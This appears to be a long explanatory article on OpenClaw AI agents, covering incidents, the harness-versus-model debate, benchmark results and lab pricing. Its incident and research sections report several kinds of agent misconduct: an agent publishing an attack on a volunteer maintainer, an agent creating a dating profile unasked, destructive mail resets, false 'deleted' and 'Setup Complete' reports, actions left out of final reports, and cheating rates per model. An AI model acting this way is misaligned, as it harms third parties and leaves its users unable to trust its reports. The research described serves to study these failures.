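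Luo had told his agent to join platforms, and a dating site for agents is a platform, so UN University goes too far in describing this as something an agent did "on its own initiative". He had authorised this general kind of action, though he didn't foresee this one. The harness worked as intended, and the main fault was an open-ended instruction combined with permission to open accounts. The model also showed poor judgement, because a considerate human assistant would have checked before telling strangers that the boss was single. OpenClaw's current default instruction to confirm "destructive or irreversible actions" might not have helped, since Luo could delete the profile.

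AFP found a worse case on the same site. The third most wanted profile, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and used no dating apps. The OECD incident monitor entry *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. But Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University told AFP that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos. If so, a person deliberately misused the software.

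### The attack on a volunteer maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to offer a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the pull request, as Willison recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The project required a human contributor, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

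The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, answer comments and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared, and they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

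The agent's SOUL.md described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how mild the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared, because the agent could edit the file.

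Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. Only the first would be an accident. The timing supports this explanation, because the code, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. However, the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages at any time, and has released no logs. These are the victim's estimates, but they seem about right.

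If it was an accident, the settings were the main cause, because the operator let a combative character publish without review. The model also contributed by responding to a rejected code change with a personal attack that nobody had requested. It is unclear which model did this, because the operator switched between several from different companies. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data but didn't protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish.

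### Testing live agents

These cases became famous because they were unusual, so they can't show how often accidents happen. Researchers have also tried to cause failures deliberately. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines for two weeks. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, unrestricted shell access and access to a Discord server, where twenty AI researchers could talk to them and try to break them.

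The paper reports eleven case studies, most of which are attacks. One agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. The team wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do.

Some of the failures could easily happen without an attacker. A researcher emailed an agent named Ash a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after repeated requests it reset its whole local mail setup. It lost access to its mail and reported the password deleted, but the message was still in the online mailbox. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. They used only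 about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, but nothing in the setup would have stopped the exchange.

In another case, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped in the middle of answers about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, with the message "An unknown error occurred". The researchers attribute this to the model provider's restrictions on political topics. A user of the open-source agent could not have learned this from the message.

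OpenClaw's maintainers objected that the researchers had tested a personal assistant designed for one user as a public bot for many, according to OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website. The objection applies to the cases where strangers extracted private data, but not to the endless scripts or the false report of a deletion, which could happen even if only one person used the agent. OpenClaw 2.0 has since added sessions for several people, so group use is now closer to the intended design.

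### Errors as a trigger

Ash's reset began with an ordinary obstacle, a missing tool. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such obstacles regularly lead to harm. The researchers ran agents in containers that simulated seven everyday problems, including a missing file, a dead web link, a refused permission and a website that limits requests. Most runs used GPT-5 in one of four harnesses, including Codex and Microsoft's Magentic-One. They also tested other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and ran a small trial of Claude Code.

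In 65% of runs with an error (1,297 of 2,000), the agent took at least one action of medium or high severity, such as reading unrelated private files, weakening a security setting or emailing a stranger. The agents' final reports left out about half of these actions. Another language model graded the runs, and human experts agreed with its labels for the type of behaviour 96.5% of the time. In 406 successful runs of the same tasks without an error, the grader found one action of medium severity and none of high severity, so the errors probably caused this behaviour.

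While the team was still setting up, an agent running on GPT-5.2 was asked to open a nonexistent text file on a researcher's website. It guessed other addresses, searched web archives, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known set of safety test questions, including requests for help with a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

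The 65% is based only on runs that contained an error, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in everyday use. The coding agents also had full access to the machine, and in some scenarios the researchers left administrator rights available without a password. They didn't test OpenClaw, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since. Still, OpenClaw runs shell commands without asking by default, which is close to the conditions of the experiment, and dead links and missing files are fairly common.

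The harness made a difference even with the same model. When the four harnesses ran GPT-5, Codex made 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims. But it also disclosed 86% of its medium- and high-severity behaviours to the user, compared with 54% for Magentic-One. Runs that went wrong tended to be longer, so the researchers considered stopping an agent after a set number of steps. In a preliminary analysis, they found that this would also keep many tasks from being finished.

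Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind *Agents of Chaos*, told Northeastern University that a user can correct a chatbot by writing "That's not what I meant", but that this is "not good enough" if agents "took real action in the real world". In half of the cases Jha and colleagues recorded, the user wouldn't have known there was anything to correct.

### Moltbook and the question of autonomy

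Moltbook, the site that Luo's agent joined, opened on January 28, 2026 as a forum where only agents could post. Accounts there discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign of what agents do when left alone. The site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but its leaked database showed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

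Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous posting from human direction by timing. An OpenClaw agent that visits Moltbook on its heartbeat, typically every four hours or more, should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so whenever they feel like it. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation:

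CoV = standard deviation of intervals / mean interval

Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a value of about 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 11 hours, which have the same mean, give a value above 1.2. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% counted as under human influence, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including the religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

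After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to log their agents in again by hand, and accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. This supports the idea that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but doesn't show that those owners dictated the posts. Neither promotional wording nor the owners' profiles matched the timing groups. A person can also schedule a post they wrote, and an agent can react to an unpredictable event with no human involved. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another study of the site, concludes that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from agents acting autonomously.

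Li's evidence is good enough to reject the claim that Moltbook showed agents developing aims on their own, but the percentages are easy to misread. Shambaugh, for example, cites the study as finding that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the site's activity. The figure is actually a share of the accounts with enough posts to classify, and it includes real agents whose owners prompted them.

The agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment also showed little initiative. People started most of the agents' actions, and even an agent told to act autonomously kept asking for detailed directions. Faulty timers explain some of this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no agent start a long-term project unprompted, even after fixing the timers.

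An account that posts every four hours with no human message is still under some human direction. Its owner chose the site, the schedule and often the personality, and Moltbook's skill file included suggested topics. Posts on those topics received 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts.

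## How much of an agent's ability comes from the framework and how much from the model

A lab's model chooses each step an OpenClaw agent takes, but people tend to credit or blame OpenClaw when the agent haggles over a car or empties a mailbox. Researchers can separate the two contributions by running one model in several harnesses and several models in one harness. Switching between well-made general-purpose harnesses usually changes a model's score by a few points out of 100, less than switching between a strong model and a weak one. But a harness that discards information the model needs, or lacks a tool it relies on, can lower the score by 30 points or more, even for the strongest models.

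### The dispute over "wrappers"

On one view, agent frameworks are thin wrappers around the labs' models. This view rests on three premises: the core loop is short and easy to copy, any competent version gets about the same work out of a given model, and agents improve mainly when a lab releases a better model. Mini-SWE-Agent, which is 100 lines long, supports the premise that the loop is easy to copy. AutoGPT supports the premise that progress comes from better models, since its 2023 loop resembled today's but it finished few real jobs. If all three premises hold, a framework adds convenience but little ability, and a lab could replace it fairly easily.

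The opposing view is that a framework draws out ability that the bare model doesn't show. A model can use only the information in its context and the tools it has, and the framework controls both. The same model may therefore fail a task in one framework and complete it in another. If such gaps are large, a model's published score measures the model and the framework together, and people outside the labs can add ability by writing better frameworks.

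An agent needs both a model and a framework, so neither can sensibly be credited with the whole result. The disagreement is about how much the result changes when one of them is replaced with a working alternative. On the wrapper view, replacing only the framework should make a small difference, and replacing only the model should make a large one.

Benchmarks don't measure everything a framework provides. For example, OpenClaw's timer and chat connections let a user ask for a reminder at noon the next day and get one, but the scores below don't include this ability. Features like these could be the reason people use an agent, even if the framework adds almost no skill.

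### Four scores

*MedicalHarness* treats a score as a sum of parts, in *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The interaction is the amount by which a particular pair does better or worse than the averages for its model and its harness would predict. For a real example, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 workplace tasks. Programs checked the files each agent left behind, gave partial credit for finished parts and gave zero to any run that broke a safety rule. Two of the models and two of the open-source harnesses scored as follows:

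| | OpenCode | Goose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 65.1 | 25.9 | 45.5 |
| **Average** | 68.1 | 48.7 | 58.4 |

The model effect is about 26 points, the average lead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves. The harness effect is about 19 points, the average lead of OpenCode over Goose. But neither average describes a choice that a user would face. Moving from Goose to OpenCode lowers the score by half a point with GPT-5.6 Sol and raises it by 39 points with Qwen. The averages predict a score of 35.8 for Qwen in Goose (Qwen's average of 45.5, plus Goose's average of 48.7, minus the overall average of 58.4). The actual score is about 10 points lower, and this difference is the interaction between model and harness.

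Part of the drop came from Qwen calling a tool that Goose doesn't have. Goose has no separate tool for reading text files, because a model can read them with a shell command, as other models in Goose did. In the 261 runs of Qwen in Goose that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, 68 of them to "read" or "read_file". It made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a reading tool. The bad calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole drop. On some other tasks in Goose, Qwen worked out the main decisions but never wrote a plan or carried it out.

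The variation in these four numbers also has no single split between harness and model, because the interaction belongs to the model as much as to the harness. *MedicalHarness* counts it toward the harness, which then accounts for 54% of the variation. If we count it toward the model instead, the model accounts for 74%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

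Qwen in Goose is an extreme case. For each of the other nine models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Within each of the five leading harnesses, the best and worst models were 11 to 15 points apart. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so the half-point difference for GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance, though a 39-point difference over 274 tasks is unlikely to be.

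### Comparing models and harnesses more widely

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, provide the best evidence for the wrapper view. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran in its own lab's harness and in Terminus-2, a simple harness that works with any lab's models. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the best and worst models were 45 points apart and the best and worst harnesses 9 points apart, a ratio of 5.2 to 1.

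That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. The models here ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were competent. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, compared models that were closer in ability and found that the harness mattered more. Moving a model called HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points, while the two model changes tested changed scores by 5.1 and 6.0 points. About 2.4 points of the harness gain came from runs that had timed out.

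The tasks usually affect an agent's score more than the framework or the model does. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of agent leaderboards, task difficulty accounted for about 33% of the variation in scores and differences between benchmarks for another 26%. The fit between particular models and harnesses accounted for little. However, most harnesses in the data appeared on only one benchmark, so the study could not estimate the harness effect well.

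METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for labs' own harnesses, even though labs put a lot of work into them. METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop that takes one action at a time. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness that generates several possible actions before each step and carries out the one with the highest rating. METR then resampled the results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

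METR's agents worked alone, whereas people often check in on Claude Code and Codex during a task. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply. METR also thought small changes to its version of Claude Code might have moderately improved the results, though giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its score.

Some leaderboards show much larger gaps. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 command-line tasks whose developers wrote Terminus to be a neutral harness. In Terminus, the model can act only by sending keystrokes to a terminal window. A personal web page, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), lists results from an earlier version of the benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's comparison of SWE-agent, a harness for software repair, with a general-purpose harness.

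| Benchmark | Model | Better harness | Worse harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | GPT-5.5 | Codex, 83.4% | Terminus 2, 78.2% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1** | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code, 83.1% | Terminus 2, 80.4% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | Claude Opus 4.6 | ForgeCode, 81.8% | Claude Code, 58.0% |
| **Holistic Agent Leaderboard** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent, 68% | General-purpose, 34% |
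| **Holistic Agent Leaderboard** | GPT-5 | SWE-agent, 46% | General-purpose, 12% |

The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard show that a specialised harness can double a model's score, but they don't show that rival general-purpose harnesses differ this much. The 24-point gap for Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. The tasks are public, so a harness developer can tune the product to them. Epoch AI also warns on its *Terminal-Bench* page that some harnesses change how much reasoning the model does, in ways that evaluators can't correct. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that the 2.1 release corrected 28 of the 89 tasks, including some that allowed too little time or memory for valid solutions to finish.

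On the corrected version, the gap for Claude Fable 5 is only slightly larger than the stated margin of error on each score. GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. GPT-6 Astra, four months after GPT-5.5, scored 87.4% in Codex, 4.0 points higher than GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, the choice of harness made about as much difference as four months of progress in OpenAI's models, although scores this high leave little room for either to help.

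One response is to compare models in a single fixed harness, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes Mini-SWE-Agent as one option. This makes comparisons more consistent but can't remove the interaction between model and harness. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol led Qwen by 6 points in OpenCode and by 46 in Goose.

Small tests also produce misleading gaps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's success rate on a customer-service benchmark by 0.267, or four of 15 tasks. The study put the noise from a single run at 0.133, or two tasks, so it presented its harness results as estimates rather than a formal test.

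### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

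ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups for testing models. The Standard harness treats models from all labs alike. It keeps the observations and the model's visible replies, in which the model can take notes, but discards its private reasoning, and it drops the oldest turns when the history grows too long. The Provider Adapter uses features provided by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves private reasoning between turns and compacts the history instead of dropping the oldest turns.

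| Model | Standard setup | Private reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, public games** | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 79% | – |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November 2026 scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quoting ARC Prize for GPT-6.2 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and Claude Fable 5.2's 79% come from different setups, so they are not directly comparable. On the Standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points.

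Both the harness and the model contributed to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on ARC Prize's games. The harness added 37 points, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of harness, so most of the gap between the two scores came from the newer model. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore half right. The comparison between the models is rough because OpenAI tested the older one on the public games, while ARC Prize's main scores for GPT-6 Astra come from games it doesn't publish.

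The harness also changed how much GPT-6 Astra gained from thinking longer. On the Standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it was at least 96.7% at every setting. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to interpret the game again at each move, and extra thinking made up for only part of the loss. The best run with the Adapter also cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

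These results show that a harness can hide most of a strong model's skill at a long task, but not that open-source frameworks add skill of their own. The Adapter's features belong to OpenAI's API, and outsiders can't read the model's hidden reasoning. An open harness can turn on the same features, as OpenAI recommends to all developers, but OpenAI still provides them.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested how much of the gain depends on such a service. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games and changed one part of the harness at a time:

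| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Old turns dropped, with notes** | 9.2 |
| **Old turns summarised, with notes** | 63.1 |
| **Old turns summarised, without notes** | 36.3 |
| **Provider Adapter, with the model's reasoning preserved** | 71.8 |

A harness that summarised old turns and invited the model to take notes got 63 of the Adapter's 72 points without sending back any private reasoning. Any open-source project could write such a harness. But Lencevicius counted only one run of each game in each setup, and chose games already known to have a large gap. Two runs of one game in the same setup scored 58 and 18. The result is good reason to think open harnesses can recover much of the gain, but the exact share is very uncertain.

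His controlled experiment shows more clearly when a harness matters. A low-cost OpenAI model had to use a fact from much earlier in a task, after the harness had dropped that part of the history. The model succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in 15 when it couldn't, slightly fewer than guessing would produce. Summer Yue's instruction not to delete anything couldn't be looked up either, because no file held a copy of it.

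### What open harnesses have added

Several open-source projects have done more than fix the Standard setup's memory. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the Standard setup. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 99.95% in an open-source harness, which saved every move to a log file and gave the model a few basic tools, including a shell and file search. The model could then search the log, write programs to analyse the game and plan several moves at a time.

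The project tested 25 games, the number in the public set, while ARC Prize's verified scores normally come from unpublished games. Developers can study the public games before a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored somewhat higher on them than on ARC Prize's official test (13.3% against 7.8%). The difference in games may explain some of the 70-point gain, but seems unlikely to explain all of it. The harness also let the model run code, which the Standard setup doesn't allow. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

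Both sides of the wrapper dispute can cite this result. Claude Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, so the model did nearly all of the problem-solving, and the harness needed little code. But the same model scored 30% without the place to store and run scripts that the harness provided.

Open harnesses can do much the same for small models. ARC Prize (2026) gave a mid-year award to Tufa Labs for "The Duck", in which a small open model plays the games by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs went on to win the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and all the winning entries can run offline, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). That score is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the Standard setup, even though open-weight models are generally some months behind the best closed ones. But Tufa Labs built its system for these games, so it is unlikely to match GPT-6.2 Astra at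 unrelated tasks such as managing a calendar.

Other projects try to improve an agent automatically. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source harness that lets the model edit its own stored prompts, memories, skills and descriptions of sub-agents. The software saves each version, so a person can undo a bad change. Prime Agent scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with a published score of 30%. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because they used the labs' published scores instead of those from their own runs in Claude Code and Codex, which were lower.

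*Recursa* (2026) keeps the model and the harness fixed and has agents improve only a collection of instructions and skills. This is a cleaner way to test whether stored knowledge helps, since a gain can't come from a better model or harness. If stored knowledge does help, two OpenClaw users with the same model and software may get different results because one has a year of good notes and skills.

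Automatic improvement doesn't guarantee better results. Karten and colleagues had three models spend days trying to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Using Prime Agent rather than another harness made little difference compared with the noise.

### Models trained for a harness

The answer also depends on the ways of working a lab trained its model for. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, the same way it deploys them in ChatGPT and Codex. It updated the Codex harness when it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two changes together made web tasks 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came from each.

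A model trained with certain tools may try to use them in frameworks that lack them. Qwen's repeated requests for a missing file reader look like an example of this, though Yao and colleagues didn't trace them to its training. Karten and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine comparisons of long tasks. With GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, Prime Agent beat the open harness pi on eight of the nine, sometimes by a wide margin. Against Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, it won six of nine, mostly narrowly. The researchers note that Prime Agent did especially well against pi, the harness whose model had not been trained around it. They give no margins of error, so the narrow wins are weak evidence that Prime Agent is better.

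A model doesn't always perform best in its own lab's harness. On Yao and colleagues' 274 general tasks, which cover ordinary office work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest in OpenClaw, an open harness, with 73.1. Its score in Codex was 69.8, the second lowest, even though it was trained with Codex's settings. OpenClaw also cost less, at about $0.32 per task compared with $0.38 for Codex. On another 26 tasks involving images and other media, Codex led with 68.8 and OpenClaw scored 60.7.

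Methods also move from harnesses into models. In 2023, ReAct described a way to make a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and BabyAGI used separate prompts to manage its to-do list. Labs now train models to reason before each tool call, so much of that code is no longer necessary. Extra structure can even lower performance. METR designed Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in the plain ReAct loop, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse.

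An open framework is therefore likely to lose any advantage that a lab can train into its next model. But harnesses won't necessarily matter less as models improve. In Yao and colleagues' study, models with higher average scores did vary less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.76. On ARC-AGI-3, however, preserving reasoning and compacting the history added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Better models can attempt longer tasks, where it matters more what the harness keeps.

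The wrapper view is mostly right about short, ordinary jobs with a strong model and a competent harness, but wrong about long tasks in which the agent has to remember what it has learned, and about weaker models that can't adapt to unfamiliar tools.

### Differences in conduct

The model also affects whether an agent does its work honestly. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates for five of the models were:

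| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

Cheating rates differ almost eightfold even between two models from the same company, so an OpenClaw agent may cheat much more often if its user switches it from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker compares models, so its figures can't show how much a better harness would reduce cheating.

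OpenAI found a similarly large difference between two of its own models when it gave them difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent like Ash, which reset its mail system because it had no tool for deleting a message, might behave quite differently with a newer model.

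Harnesses also affect how models behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. This fits Jha and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 disclosed more of its harmful actions in Codex than in Magentic-One.

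These instructions are in Codex, not in the model, so someone who runs GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenClaw's own loop doesn't get them automatically. The user could add a similar rule to AGENTS.md but may need to test it again after switching to another model.

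## How the labs' prices and terms of access shape open frameworks

A lab can push users to switch an agent to another model by raising its prices, narrowing what a subscription covers or refusing to serve a framework at all. Anthropic changed its rules on open frameworks repeatedly in 2026, mainly over whether a flat subscription would cover OpenClaw use. OpenClaw users who paid by the token could still use Anthropic's models.

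### What it means to depend on a lab

A framework depends on a lab to the extent that its users would get less done, or pay more for the same work, if that lab withdrew and they moved to the best remaining model. It depends on the labs as a group to the extent that users would be worse off moving to the best open-weight model. Suppose three labs' models score 80, 79 and 78 on a test, and the best open-weight model scores 70. Users would lose one point if the top lab withdrew and ten if all three did.

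The software still works almost unchanged after either loss. OpenClaw could always run many models, but in early 2026 it recommended a Claude Pro or Max subscription with Opus 4.6, partly for "better prompt-injection resistance". This meant that the model was less likely to obey instructions planted in an email or a web page. A forced switch to another model could therefore make an agent easier to attack as well as less capable.

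A lab can also withdraw a single model, and not always by choice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026), the US government restricted its export days later, and users in other countries lost access. The model came back around the start of July, and on July 8 Anthropic limited it to customers who paid by use. An OpenClaw user abroad who had built a routine around Fable 5 had to change models in June, then start paying by use in July to keep using Fable 5.

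### Flat plans, metered tokens and caching

A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, such as $20 for Claude Pro, and can use the model up to limits that reset every few hours and every week. An API customer pays for each token. A lab can afford to set a plan's limits well above what the fee would buy through the API, as long as most subscribers use far less than the limits allow.

Caching lowers the API price of rereading an unchanged opening of the context by reusing earlier computation. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes, or twice the ordinary price for an hour. Reading stored text normally costs a tenth of the ordinary price, or a twentieth with Claude Opus 5.5. Each use renews the stored copy for free. The storage time runs from the start of a request, so if an answer takes four minutes to write, the next request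 has about one minute left to use a five-minute copy.

Caching matters a great deal for agents because each call in the loop rereads the text from earlier calls. In the ten-call task described earlier, the model reads 95,000 tokens, which costs 38 cents at Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million. With five-minute caching, the task costs 8.6 cents, because the harness pays to store 14,000 distinct tokens and reads the other 81,000 from the cache. If the harness breaks the cache by changing the start of the prompt, the same task costs more than four times as much.

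### What an idle agent costs

Suppose an agent checks for news every 30 minutes, day and night, and reads 15,000 tokens each time. That is 48 calls and 720,000 input tokens a day, or 21.6 million in 30 days. Suppose also that each check takes one call and that the text never changes. At Anthropic's November 2026 prices, the input for 30 days would cost:

| Model | No caching | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
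|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | $172.80 | $216.00 | $4.56 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $86.40 | $108.00 | $4.44 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | $43.20 | $54.00 | $2.22 |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | $2.16 | $2.70 | $0.22 |

When checks run 30 minutes apart, the five-minute cache costs more than no cache, because the user pays an extra 25% at every check to store a copy that expires before the next one. With the one-hour cache, the user pays the higher storage price once, and each later check renews the copy.

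OpenClaw's default cache lifetime for Anthropic's API is five minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt caching*, and its default check runs every 30 minutes. An installation with default settings therefore falls in the most expensive column. A user can fix this by changing `cacheRetention` from "short" to "long". For its recent models, OpenAI stores text for at least 30 minutes at 1.25 times the input price, or for at least 12 hours at 2.5 times.

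Real bills will differ from the table. The model also writes output at each check, even if only NO_REPLY and some reasoning before it. At 200 tokens per check, output from Opus 5.5 would add $5.76 a month, more than the cost of the input with a one-hour cache. A check that opens the inbox needs a second call, which adds little because it comes within seconds and can use the stored copy.

The length of the conversation matters much more. OpenClaw runs the default check in the agent's main conversation, so the model rereads the conversation so far each time. In March 2026, a developer added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session. According to the note on the change in OpenClaw's code history, this reduces the tokens used per heartbeat from roughly 100,000 to between 2,000 and 5,000. With 100,000 tokens of context, an idle agent on Opus 5.5 would cost $720 a month with the five-minute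 cache and about $30 with the one-hour cache. With a fresh session each time, it would cost between $14 and $36 even on the default cache setting.

An agent that does nothing useful all month can cost from a few dollars to several hundred, depending on settings that few users will look at. A subscriber on a flat plan isn't charged separately for this usage, but the lab still has to do the computation.

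### Anthropic's rules in 2026

When a subscriber signs in to Claude Code, the program receives a login token that proves who the user is. Some open harnesses used these tokens and identified themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, so their users got the subscription price in another program. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking these harnesses. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. The new filters also banned some accounts by mistake. Shihipar said that Anthropic had lifted those bans and that the API was the supported way to connect, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026).

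Between February 17 and 20, Anthropic added the restriction to its terms. Credentials from Free, Pro and Max accounts could be used only with Claude Code and Claude's own website, and everything else needed an API key, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. After an outcry, Anthropic said nothing was changing. Engineer's Codex pointed out that NanoClaw's setup process did what the new wording prohibited. Both claims can be right, since the January block already enforced what the terms described, but many tools had carried on despite it.

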